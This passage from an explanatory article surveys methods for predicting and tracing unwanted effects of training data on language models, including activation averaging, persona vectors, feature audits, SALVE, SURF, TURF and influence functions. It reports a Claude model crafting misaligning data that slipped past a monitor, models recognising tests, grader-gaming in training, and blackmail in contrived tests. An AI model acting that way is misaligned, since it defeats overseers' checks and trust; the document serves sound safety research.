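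This is hard to explain if those answers were the only source of the traits. It makes more sense if the teacher's other answers also carry the traits, because those answers remain after the deletion with nothing to counteract them. Answers from another teacher might supply the missing counterexamples, much as the rare dogs photographed indoors can correct a network that relies on the background. This is only a possible explanation, because Engels and Nanda do not know which examples or features of the data pass the traits on. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda report in *GhostBusters* that language models can often find the source of a behaviour when the documents show it openly, but that this is much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset.

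Data can also get past a screen that works well on ordinary material. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed a Claude model to produce training data that would misalign a small research model without alerting a monitor. The monitor resembled those Anthropic uses on its own training data, and Claude could practise against it. After enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play.

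The search was deliberately one-sided, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences, so the result is not an estimate of how often harmful data would pass by accident. It does show that data can pass the monitor and still be unsafe. It also complicates Marks and colleagues' comparison with a child who plays a bully in a school play. Their account suggests that a model trained on villains' lines should learn to play a part, but here training on fiction affected how the model behaved as itself.

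Developers can run into a milder version of the same problem without an adversary. If they keep rewriting a dataset until it passes a particular monitor, they may remove only what that monitor detects and leave the cause of the side effect in place. Ye and colleagues guarded against this in their own search by using separate judges for the final scores. Developers could similarly reserve one monitor for the final check, although two language models may well fail to detect the same problems.

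## Can measurements inside the model reveal the effect before training?

Developers can also run candidate data through the model they plan to fine-tune and measure its activations without changing any weights. They then summarise these activations and work out which behaviour the summary points towards.

There is some reason to expect that measuring activations before training can reveal the effect. In the earlier linear model, the training examples' activations determined which other prompts fine-tuning would affect. Directions in activation space also seem to last through training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for traits such as sycophancy, taken from early stages of pretraining, still steered the finished assistants in two open model families.

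### Adding the average of the data

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, use the average activation to imitate training:

1. Run the model on every training example and record the activations at the last token, when the model has processed the whole example.
2. Average them over the dataset, separately for each layer. Call the result $\bar h$.
3. Ask the model test questions, such as what its favourite animal is, and add a multiple of the average to its activations $a$ in every layer: $\tilde a = a + \alpha \bar h$.
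4. Count how often the answers show the behaviour, and compare this with the unaltered model.

Unlike the average in Li and colleagues' distance measure, this one covers the answers as well as the prompts.

The researchers tested the method on data from teachers with hidden preferences. One teacher loved pandas and continued lists of numbers. The others favoured New York City, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom and answered ordinary questions. People and language models had removed any examples that seemed related to the preference. GPT-4o found nothing in the remaining data, even though its instructions explained subliminal learning and listed signs to look for. The table shows how often the model Qwen3-14B named each favourite:

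| Preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are close. For Reagan, the method got the direction right but predicted a rise of 13 percentage points instead of 89. For New York, it predicted a rise, but the preference almost vanished. All four predicted rises were between 7 and 13 points, while the real changes ranged from −72 to +89, so the predictions were a very poor guide to the size of the effect. For a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the panda prediction was also much too low (23.2%, compared with 63.4% after training).

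Most of the fall in the New York rate came from fine-tuning in general, because fine-tuning on ordinary data from a teacher without the preference reduced the rate even further, to 0.8%. The biased data may have pushed the rate slightly in the predicted direction. Wang and colleagues also counted places named in this model's written reasoning, so it would have scored lower if it considered fewer cities before answering.

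Common answers may also be less stable in general. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked how often models named different animals during fine-tuning on unbiased data. The more probable an animal was at the start, the more its probability fluctuated, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings. The changes had no consistent direction. A forecast therefore needs to account for the changes that fine-tuning on unbiased data would cause, and an average of the biased data alone does not provide that information.

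### Choosing the multiplier

The prediction depends heavily on the multiplier $\alpha$. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported what they describe as the strongest sign of the behaviour that appears while the model still writes coherently. A multiplier of 0 leaves the model unchanged, so the strongest result cannot be lower than the original rate. The rule therefore could not have predicted the fall for New York.

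Picking the highest result also exaggerates small effects. Suppose a dataset has no effect, and someone measures the rate at nine multipliers with a random error of 2 points each. On average, the highest of the nine will be about 3 points above the true rate. The researchers guarded against this by ignoring changes below a threshold, but they used different thresholds for different models and tasks.

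They also published some results for individual multipliers, including negative ones, which subtract the average. The Reagan column below uses 256 examples to compute the average. The other two show how often the model complied with attack prompts, and come from harmless instruction data that either did or did not discuss safety:

| Multiplier | Names Reagan | Unsafe answers, data about safety | Unsafe answers, other data |
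|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3% | 48% | 40% |
| −1 | 6% | 46% | 41% |
| 0 | 9% | 41% | 41% |
| 1 | 17% | 43% | 47% |
| 2 | 18% | 47% | 52% |
| 3 | 10% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Real training | 98% | 42% | 45% |

For Reagan, adding the average raises the rate and subtracting it lowers the rate, as we would expect if the average contained the preference. For the data about safety, adding and subtracting both raise the rate, so the rise is poor evidence about what those data teach. A random vector lowered the rate to 36%, so not every disturbance makes the model less safe. At a multiplier of 3, the model had begun to produce repetitive nonsense, so the low rates there are not a sign of safety.

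This breakdown limits the method because the average contains everything the examples have in common, such as their format, and the hidden preference is only a small part of it. Suppose the average is $(10, 0.5)$, where the first number represents the format and the second the preference. Adding twice this average increases the preference by 1 but the format by 20, so the model may break down before the preference shows. Subtracting the average for ordinary data, say $(10, 0.1)$, would leave $(0, 0.4)$, which a researcher could multiply by much more. This requires a comparison dataset that differs from the first only in the preference.

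Mixing in examples without the preference would make the problem worse. If only 1% of the examples carry the preference, it contributes a hundredth as much to the average, but the model still breaks down at about the same multiplier. Wang and colleagues did not test mixtures. They found that four examples were enough to predict some increase for Reagan, and they attribute this partly to all the examples coming from the biased teacher.

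The method is at least faster than fine-tuning. Predictions took 449 to 708 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 1,708 to 7,371 seconds for fine-tuning, a reduction of 73% to 90%. A fairer test would set the multiplier and threshold using datasets with known effects, then apply them unchanged to new datasets. Chen and colleagues set the weights of their text-based forecaster this way.

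### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers screen training data with persona vectors, the directions in activation space mentioned earlier that each represent a trait such as dishonesty. To extract one, researchers ask a model the same questions under instructions that encourage the trait and instructions that discourage it, then take the difference between the two sets' average activations. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses similar directions to monitor a model during training. It combines 30 questions with five encouraging and five discouraging instructions, which gives 150 activations with the trait and 150 without it.

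To screen a dataset, researchers run the original model on it and measure how far its activations point along the vector $v$. If $\mu_D$ is the average for the dataset and $\mu_C$ the average for a comparison dataset, the score is

$$\frac{(\mu_D-\mu_C)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

With $v=(0.6, 0.8)$ and a difference of $(0.5, 1)$ between the averages, the score is 1.1. A difference of $(8, -6)$ is much larger but gives a score of 0, because it is at right angles to $v$. The method can therefore miss a big change if nobody has made a vector for it.

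*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 work found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a vector and how strongly the model then showed the trait. But researchers can measure that movement only after training. To screen data before training, they must assume that data pointing along the vector will also move the model along it.

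Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested this with data that were false but not harmful. They wrote answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports at five levels of wrongness, and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level separately. With the mathematics data, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme. The scores for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism, measured before training, also rose with the level of wrongness in all four subjects. Within a subject, the vectors would thus have ranked the datasets roughly by how much harm they did.

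In a second experiment, the researchers invented a false outcome for each of 12 recent news events. For one dataset, they told a model to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. For another, they described a world in which the false outcome had happened, so that the model had a coherent story to tell. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning. The data from the model told to assert a falsehood caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, but both kinds of data had similar persona scores on every trait. The scores reflected that the data were false, but did not predict how much the data would misalign the model.

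Filters that read the text did even worse. The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any false dataset, and GPT-4o flagged at most 1.2%, although both flagged at least 76% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

A different internal measurement predicted the harm better, but it can only be made after training. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to measure how much more strongly the model represented the real outcome as true than the false one. Among models told to assert the falsehood, this remaining belief in the truth correlated with misalignment at 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. The researchers think the models become misaligned because they assert something they do not believe.

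In the first experiment, the probability that the original model assigned to the wrong answers also helped predict the effect of training. The lower it was, the more misaligned the model became, with correlations above 0.8 on the first set of questions. But this measurement could not have distinguished between the two versions of a news event, because both contain the same falsehood and the original model assigns it the same low probability in each case.

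Two behaviours can also look related in a model's activations but not in conversation, or the reverse. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared 24 copies of a model, each fine-tuned to show a different trait. In all 276 pairs of copies, the activations had shifted in partly similar directions, even when the traits were opposites, because about half of each shift was a general effect of fine-tuning. Of the six groups of behaviours that tended to change together, only empathy also appeared in the activations more clearly than chance would explain. Researchers therefore need to test whether a vector predicts the behaviour it is named after.

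### Features in preference data

Persona vectors can detect only traits that someone chose in advance. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) instead start with a large collection of features and use the data to identify which ones matter. They get the features from a sparse autoencoder, the same kind of tool researchers used to find the "toxic persona" in GPT-4o, and group features that are often active together into concepts.

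Their main method for auditing preference data works as follows:

1. Record which features are active in the preferred and the rejected answer of each pair.
2. Sort the pairs into groups by topic, using the features of both answers but ignoring which answer was preferred.
3. For each feature of a concept, give the pair +1 if the feature is active only in the preferred answer, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The average over the concept's features is the pair's score $u$.
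4. For each group and concept, compare the average score inside the group with the average outside it:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{inside}}[u]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{outside}}[u].$$

Suppose refusal features are active in 30% of preferred answers and 50% of rejected ones in a group of dangerous requests, so the average score is −0.20. In the rest of the data, the average might be +0.05, only because preferred answers are longer and activate more features of every kind. The difference of −0.25 suggests that training will make the model refuse dangerous requests less often.

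Bhalla and colleagues applied this method to Dolci, the real post-training data published with Olmo 3. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's example answers, predicted from the preference data how each concept would change, and then ran the preference training. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in the observed changes ($R^2=0.9$). A second version of the method, which predicts effects limited to particular kinds of prompt, explained 58%. Many of these kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data, perhaps too little to change the model noticeably.

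The audit found that some pairs in Dolci rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and after preference training the model resisted harmful requests less well on standard safety tests. The second version found rarer problems, including flattering answers to speculative physics questions and links to help on sensitive topics. Both the flattery and the links became more common after training, and nearly all the links were invented.

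This is the most realistic test of the methods described here, but the 90% figure comes from a kind of in-distribution test, because the researchers measured the changes on prompts from Dolci and used the same features for the prediction and the outcome. The figure therefore does not show that the method can predict side effects on subjects absent from the data. The safety tests are better evidence because they used separate prompts. The paper also highlights its most striking findings, so it is hard to tell how many of the other warnings would have been false.

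Bhalla and colleagues could not always remove an effect, even when they knew the concept behind it. They tried several remedies, such as subtracting a concept's score from the reward during training. For the rare problems, the best remedy reduced the behaviour on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the invented links. When they deleted examples of questionable fan fiction, preference training still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They suspect that related examples that the deletion rule missed had the same effect.

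### Searching for a hidden instruction

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes SALVE, a method that summarises a dataset as a written instruction. To try to recover the system prompt that gave a teacher model its preference, SALVE searches for the prompt under which the original model assigns the highest probability to the data.

Let $s^*$ be the teacher's prompt and $P_s$ the model's probabilities under another prompt $s$. The average loss on the teacher's answers is

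$$L(s)=H(P_{s^*})+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{s^*}\,\|\,P_s).$$

The first term measures the randomness of the teacher's answers and does not depend on $s$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, which is zero only when $s=s^*$. With unlimited data, the true prompt therefore has the lowest loss, but nobody can try every possible text.

SALVE narrows the search in three stages. It first replaces the system prompt's tokens with 128 adjustable vectors, called a soft prompt, and tunes them by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. These vectors need not correspond to any words. SALVE then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt, which often produces a readable version. Finally, it builds the text sentence by sentence. In each of 12 rounds, it generates 16 continuations for each of the four best candidates, measures the loss of all 64 on 256 training examples, and keeps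 the four with the lowest loss.

The main test used 10,000 number lists from each of four teachers, which loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls. In 18 of 20 attempts, SALVE's prompt named the right animal. Seven other search methods never named it in 20 attempts each, and the method that SALVE extends did so seven times. The table compares the prompts by their loss on the lists and by how often the original model named the animal when it received them:

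| System prompt | Loss | Names the animal |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's | 0.410 | 98% |
| Found by SALVE | 0.437 | 88% |
| The model's default | 0.516 | 5% |
| None | 0.523 | 4% |

One control tested whether SALVE would find a striking prompt regardless of the data, which would make the search useless. The researchers replaced a growing share of the lists with random numbers or with lists from an unbiased model. SALVE generally stopped naming the animal at about the same point as fine-tuning stopped passing on the preference. The eagle was the exception, because the students tended to answer "Qwen".

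Another control used real preference data. From 740,000 pairs, the researchers took the 25,000 selected pairs that had transmitted sycophancy and the 25,000 that had transmitted misalignment, and compared them with a random set. To avoid reading too much into the prompts that SALVE found, they had one language model guess five changes in behaviour from each prompt and another check whether any guess was right. For almost every model, at least one of three attempts on the selected pairs produced a revealing prompt. The random pairs almost always produced generic prompts, with scores near zero.

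The revealing prompts were not always clear. One for sycophancy contained a promise to give only compliments, followed by an unrelated remark about carbohydrates. Another attempt on the same data produced a prompt about recommending a film, which showed little sign of sycophancy. A developer who did not already know what the prompts were meant to reveal would have to decide which parts to take seriously.

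SALVE also identified the animal in data that had almost no effect on two Llama models under the usual fine-tuning method. The preference did appear when the researchers trained only the models' token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) or added 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt. SALVE therefore detects what a model could learn from the data. Training settings affect this less than they affect what a particular student learns.

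The prompt search was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from steering instead of a prompt. In about a third of these runs, the search found a prompt that named the animal but returned a different prompt, in some cases probably because a generic description fitted the data better. Real datasets could cause the same problem, since a single short prompt may describe their tone and format but leave out a weak side effect. The researchers suggest dividing the data into parts and finding a prompt for each.

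### What each method needs

The methods differ most in what a developer has to suspect beforehand:

| Method | Needed in advance | Cost | Test on mixed or realistic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the average | Questions about the suspected behaviour, and a multiplier | 10% to 27% of the fine-tuning time | No mixtures |
| Persona vectors | A list of traits and a comparison dataset | One pass through the data, after extracting the vectors | False datasets written for the experiment |
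| Feature audit | Preferred and rejected answers, and a trained autoencoder | A pass through the data, plus training the autoencoder | Real preference data, including actual training |
| SALVE | No particular trait, but the effect must fit into a short text | Probably close to that of fine-tuning a small model | Diluted number lists and selected real preference pairs |

SALVE's search scores 768 candidates on 256 examples each, which takes roughly as much computation as reading the 10,000 number lists 20 times. Tuning the soft prompt beforehand adds to this. The students trained on the lists for ten passes, and a training pass typically takes two to three times as much computation as a reading pass. For a dataset of this size, training a student and testing it might therefore take about as much computation as SALVE. But SALVE can identify a trait nobody thought to test for, and its search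 would not take more computation on a larger dataset, because it always uses 256 examples.

A developer could combine the methods by using SALVE or a feature audit to suggest what might change, then writing test questions about it. But each research group used its own datasets and measure of success, so we can't tell from their results which method is best, or whether any of them beats a language model that simply reads the data. Ye and colleagues offer their collection for such comparisons, though it would be a hard test because it includes many weak side effects.

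## How are unwanted changes found and traced before release?

Forecasts based on the training data or a model's activations can miss side effects, so developers also test the model after training and before release. They look for odd behaviour, trace it to part of the training data, and retrain with that part changed to confirm that it was the cause.

### Searching with SURF

SURF, the tool that found many of the faults in Tülu 3, looks for prompts that make a model fail in a way that somebody has described. The description is a rubric, which names a behaviour such as contradicting the user and explains when it is inappropriate. Murray and colleagues first had a language model break down the prompts in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data into short attributes, such as "The query is in Russian". SURF then repeats a loop:

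1. Draw up to five attributes at random and have a language model write a prompt that fits all of them. Do this about 360 times.
2. Give each prompt to the model under test.
3. Have a judge model score each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric. A score above 70 means a clear failure.
4. Keep the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far, and draw the next attributes from those prompts.

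In the first round, every attribute is equally likely. After that, the weight of an attribute $a$ is

$$w(a)=\sum_j s_j\cdot\mathbf{1}[a\in A_j],$$

where $s_j$ is the score of the $j$th prompt that SURF has kept and $A_j$ is the set of attributes behind that prompt. The last factor is 1 if $a$ is in the set and 0 if it is not. Suppose SURF has kept three prompts. A formal question about history scored 90, a formal and very short question scored 60, and a question about history in Russian scored 30. "Formal" then has a weight of 150, "history" 120, "very short" 60 and "Russian" 30. Dividing by the total of 360 gives the probabilities for the next draw, so SURF picks "formal" 42% of the time and "Russian" 8% of the time.

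Later rounds can only recombine attributes drawn in the first round, because an attribute that appears in none of the kept prompts has a weight of zero. Murray and colleagues typically run 15 searches in parallel to get more variety, but this may still not be enough to find a fault that needs an unusual combination. If there were 10,000 attributes and a fault needed two particular ones together, the chance that at least one of the 5,400 prompts in the first round combined them would be about one in 900. SURF could find such a fault only if one of the two attributes, or something similar to it, raised the score by itself.

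The researchers ran SURF on seven models. The table shows how many of the 75 final prompts from each search led to a violation:

| Model | Refusing harmless requests | Wrongly contradicting the user | Ignoring needs such as distress | Needless code | Needless mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 52% | 12% | 28% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 39% | 91% | 15% | 0% |
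| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 9% | 39% | 32% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 23% | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 | 13% | 12% | 88% | 12% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100% | 13% | 60% | 4% | 24% |
| Tülu 3 | 97% | 85% | 100% | 47% | 13% |

Some of the failures are strange. When a user told Claude Opus 4.5 that they had accidentally locked their son in his room, the model treated the message as a riddle whose answer was a donkey. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write an ordinary function, apparently because the request contained the words "invoice" and "voucher".

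The percentages do not measure how often these models fail in ordinary use. Twenty rounds of 15 parallel searches produce 108,000 prompts, and the table covers only the 75 that ranked highest. Tülu 3 may also look worse than the others partly because the attributes came from its own training data, which made the search more likely to include cues the model had learned.

The failures were at least repeatable. For nine of the searches, the researchers took the 45 best prompts, reworded each one 20 times and collected 100 answers to every version. The average failure rate was usually in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered it only slightly.

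### A public catalogue and a private audit

Other searches differ from SURF mainly in how they find prompts and how much they let the tester do. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, catalogues more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour, with over 175,000 transcripts from six open models. The researchers used two kinds of search. One gradually changes prompts to bring out a behaviour, using the model's internal workings to guide the changes. The other simply generates and tests a huge number of prompts.

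They then collected many more answers to the successful prompts. Some behaviours appeared every time and others in only 1% of answers. Trying each prompt once would usually miss the rarer ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. Other models encouraged users to harm themselves. The catalogue does not explain why these behaviours occur, and it covers only answers to a single message.

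Chowdhury and colleagues put much of their effort into the judge, because an automated search exploits any gap in a rubric. Their first judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as a harmful recommendation, so the search found prompts that scored well without producing the intended behaviour. This is shortcut learning again, but by the search instead of the network. The researchers had people label the transcripts from the search and revised each rubric until the judge consistently agreed with their labels.

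Companies can test a model in longer and more realistic situations before release. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes an audit of 2,600 sessions based on about 1,300 mostly handwritten scenarios. In each session, an investigator model can write the system prompt, play the user, invent tool results, and rewind the conversation to try something else. Some sessions give the tested model a real but isolated computer. A judge then scores the behaviour on several dozen scales, which can reveal dishonesty in a scenario designed to test something else.

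The number of sessions limits what an audit can find. A behaviour that appears in one session in 1,000 has a 7% chance of never appearing in 2,600 independent sessions. For a behaviour that appears in one session in 10,000, the chance is 77%. Investigators make detection more likely by steering sessions towards problem behaviour, but this only helps with the kinds of problem that their scenarios suggest.

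A model might also behave better when it can tell it is being tested. Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 to rate how likely various transcripts were to be artificial. The model easily distinguished fully simulated sessions from 89 real ones, which Anthropic calls concerning. It had more trouble with sessions that continued real work on an isolated computer. When researchers altered the model's activations to make it less aware of being tested, its behaviour changed only moderately. This is somewhat reassuring, provided they altered the right activations.

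### What a description leaves out

All of these searches start from a description of a failure or a situation. OpenAI could have used SURF to look for unnecessary mentions of goblins, but only if it already suspected there were too many. Even then, a judge that evaluates one answer at a time would have classified the mention as a charming metaphor. A habit that is harmless in each answer shows up only when someone compares word counts across thousands of answers or between two versions of a model.

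Dishonesty, by contrast, is a familiar failure that any developer would think to describe, yet the link between Claude Opus 4.7's dishonesty and the business data that caused it became clear only after release. A good description doesn't help if the tests never give the model an opportunity to misbehave.

Some methods depend less on knowing in advance what to look for. People who tried Opus 4.8 before its release reported that it sometimes told them to go to bed, which testers probably wouldn't have thought to test for. Anthropic also had a model summarise several hundred thousand reinforcement learning transcripts and rate each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. In roughly 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 had speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task.

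That review could find problems nobody had defined precisely, but it covered only training tasks, so it could miss side effects that appear elsewhere. Anthropic also had another Claude model review its assessment, which pointed out that no test specifically measured whether Opus 4.8 games its training. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of this.

### Tracing a fault with TURF

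Once a search has found a faulty answer, TURF looks for training examples with similar answers and asks what their prompts have in common. It first needs an index of the training data. For every example, a language model lists ten attributes of the prompt and ten of the answer. A program then sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 groups with similar meanings. After that, each fault takes four steps:

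1. List the attributes of the faulty answer and select those most responsible for the failure.
2. Find the 1,000 answer attributes in the training data that are closest in meaning to these.
3. Look at the prompts of the examples they came from, and count how often each group of prompt attributes occurs.
4. Match every attribute of the prompt that caused the fault to a group. The one with the highest count is the suspected trigger.

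When Tülu 3 answered an elaborately worded question with a program, the selected attribute was that the answer contained extensive code. Of the 1,000 training examples TURF picked, 831 had formal and elaborate vocabulary. When the model said that Ai2 had created another company's AI, the suspected trigger was a question about who created an AI model. Only 212 of the 1,000 examples contained such a question, but that is still strong evidence, because just 220 of the 940,000 prompts in the data are about identity. A random selection of 1,000 would include about 0.2 of them on average. Counts need this comparison because an attribute such as "The query is in English" would have a high count for almost any fault.

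Building the index takes the most computation because a language model has to describe the entire dataset, but developers can reuse it for every later fault. TURF relies on a language model being able to put both the fault and its trigger into words, so it could not explain why lists of numbers make a student model fond of owls. It also finds only a correlation, so Murray and colleagues retrained Tülu 3 to test the two explanations described earlier.

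### Influence functions

Influence functions use gradients instead of descriptions. They estimate how the model would have behaved if one example had been missing from its training data. Let $\theta$ be the trained weights, $n$ the number of training examples and $\ell(z,\theta)$ the loss on a single example $z$. Let $m(\theta)$ be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a certain harmful answer. Removing $z$ and training again would change this measure by about

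$$m(\theta_{-z})-m(\theta)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla m(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta).$$

Here $\theta_{-z}$ is the weights after training without $z$. The gradients $\nabla m$ and $\nabla\ell$ measure how the behaviour and the loss on $z$ change with each weight, and $\top$ turns the first into a row so that the product is a single number. $H$ is the Hessian, or curvature, of the average training loss, and $H^{-1}$ is its inverse. The inverse increases the estimate in directions where the loss is nearly flat, because the other examples constrain the weights only weakly there.

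We can check the formula on a model with one weight that learns the average of ten numbers. With a loss of $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$, the gradient is $\theta-z$ and $H$ is 1. If the average is 5 and we remove a 14, the formula predicts a change of $(5-14)/10=-0.9$. The true change is −1, since the other nine numbers average 4. If we remove two 14s, the two predictions add up to −1.8, but the true change is −2.25. The error grows as we remove more of the data, and developers usually want to remove more than one example.

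For a model with eight billion weights, $H$ would have 64 billion billion entries, so researchers must approximate it. They also need a gradient for every training example, which takes about as much computation as one training pass over the data. The formula assumes that training has settled at the bottom of a smooth valley and would settle in the same one if the example were removed. But Summers and Dinneen's experiments showed that changing one weight very slightly can send training somewhere else. Influence functions are therefore better at describing an existing model than at predicting the result of another run.

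Researchers usually add up many such estimates. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study that added them up for each kind of document to find where a language model's social reasoning came from. Attribution can also help debug commercial models. According to *Where do LLM values come from*, Anthropic found that certain datasets had caused Claude to present details from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI as if they were real.

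Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Influence* that influence functions usually start from a single test answer, which can bias the results. If the answer happens to mention tax, they may select training examples about tax whether or not those examples cause the behaviour. Kowal and colleagues instead measure each example's influence on a concept such as evil. When they removed examples to make models more or less evil, this approach worked best on every dataset they tried, and approximations that need less computation often did about as well as ordinary influence functions.

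### Datamodels

A datamodel measures the effect of examples by actually leaving them out. Researchers train many models on different random subsets of the data, measure the behaviour of each one, and fit a linear regression that predicts the behaviour from the subset $S$:

$$\hat m(S)=b_0+\sum_{i\in S}b_i.$$

The constant $b_0$ is the predicted level without any of the examples, and $b_i$ is the estimated effect of including example $i$.

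This avoids the Hessian and accounts for everything that happens in training, but it needs many training runs. If each run includes a random half of the data and the results vary by $\sigma$ between runs, then $R$ runs measure each effect with an error of about $2\sigma/\sqrt{R}$. If $\sigma$ is 5 percentage points for the rate of harmful answers, measuring a single example's effect to within 0.05 points would take 40,000 runs. A developer who only wanted to compare 20 source datasets could measure each one's effect to within about one point in 100 runs. *STRIDE* tries to avoid retraining. It learns changes to a model's activations that imitate training on different subsets, then uses those changes to compute a score for each example.

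The regression also assumes that effects add up. Suppose 1,000 examples teach the same unwanted behavior, and any 100 of them are enough to produce it. A random half of the data contains about 500 of these examples, so every model in the experiment learns the behavior, and the regression estimates that each example has no effect. An influence function would also find almost no effect from removing one example, because the other 999 would still produce the behavior. Both methods would miss that the examples together cause the problem.

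### A test on real preference data

Most tests of data attribution use flaws that researchers planted, but Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, 2026) uses one that arose by accident. During preference training, the seven-billion-weight version of Ai2's OLMo 2 began to comply with harmful requests that included an instruction about format. For instance, it refused to write a false message about a competitor, but complied 95% of the time when the user added "no more than 50 words". Before preference training, it had refused both versions.

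To trace the fault, they looked at the activations of the model from before preference training. They generated 150 harmful requests that only the later model fulfilled. For each, they took the average activations on the later model's answer and subtracted those on the earlier model's refusal. The average of these differences, $b$, represents the change in behaviour. For each training pair, they similarly subtracted the activations on the rejected answer from those on the preferred one, which gives a vector $d$. They then ranked all 378,000 pairs by

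$$\frac{b\cdot d}{\lVert b\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert},$$

which is highest for pairs that push the model in the direction in which it had changed.

In the pairs at the top of the list, the preferred answer complied with an objectionable request and the rejected one refused. GPT-4o had graded the answers when Ai2 built the dataset, and it may have given too much credit for following detailed instructions. The researchers then repeated the preference training with altered data and tested it on 120 harmful requests from real users:

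| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Keep those pairs but swap the preferred and rejected answers | 78% |
| Remove every pair with an answer from any of four suspect models | 84% |

Ranking the pairs with the new method cost about $30 in computation. A gradient-based method cost $320, and using a language model to judge each answer's toxicity cost $500. When the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, the new method reduced the behaviour more than either alternative. At the smallest number of removals, both alternatives did better.

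The 84% is less certain than it looks because it is the best of four results. Twenty models had written the answers in the dataset, and the researchers used four versions of their rankings to choose which models to exclude. Each version led them to exclude a different set of four models. A developer could also try several sets, but would then need fresh test questions to measure how much the best one helped.

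Xiao and Aranguri also tried to find changes without describing them first. They compared random training pairs with the changes in the model's answers to random user prompts, and grouped those that pointed in similar directions. In one group, the model complied more often with harmful requests, while in others it wrote longer greetings or used new formatting. This method is promising because it needs no rubric, but the researchers do not claim that it would have revealed the role of the instruction about format.

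Outsiders could do this work only because Ai2 publishes its data and saves a copy of the model after each stage. Ai2 quotes the Goodfire team as saying, about a related project, that they didn't have to guess which part of the training was responsible because they could change one part and measure the result.

### Deleting examples and replacing answers

In the OLMo 2 experiment, swapping the answers worked better than deleting the pairs. The difference was much greater in the Gemini study described earlier, where Engels and Nanda found that deleting suspicious prompts did not remove a model's unwanted traits. Their method shows why replacing answers is often a better test of a cause than deleting data.

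Engels and Nanda of Google DeepMind trained the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and varied only the source of the answers. With answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model often doubted that the year was really 2026 and used blackmail in a contrived test. Both traits largely disappeared with the answers from Olmo's own data, which other developers' models had written, so the difference must have come from the answers.

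They then looked for the responsible answers. For the confusion about dates, they selected the 734 prompts where either answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail the 540 where either answer involved role-play. They retrained the model with four combinations:

| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Mostly absent |
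| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Present |
| Deleted | Olmo's answers | Mostly absent |

The first two rows suggest that the selected answers control the trait, but the third shows that the trait does not need them. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose each of Gemini's 734 answers about dates pushes the model towards the trait by 1, and each of its other 9,266 answers by 0.05, for a total of about 1,197. Deleting the 734 answers leaves 463, which may still be enough to produce the trait. Replacing them with answers that push by 1 in the opposite direction gives −271. A developer who tried only deletion would wrongly conclude that the answers about dates had nothing to do with the trait.

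The evidence is clearer for dates than for blackmail. Other selections affected the confusion about dates no more than their size would suggest, but almost every selection affected blackmail. Using Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts that involved refusals was enough to increase blackmail. Engels and Nanda think that Gemini blackmails because it tends to role-play, a tendency that many kinds of answer could pass on.

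Replacing the answers did not help with a third trait, in which the model expressed distress after a user repeatedly told it that it was wrong. The trait weakened when the researchers switched from Gemini's usual prompts to Olmo's, but which model wrote the answers hardly mattered. Replacing answers also requires a teacher without the trait, so if every available model has it, the developer has to train a better teacher first.

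### Rebalancing and inoculation prompting

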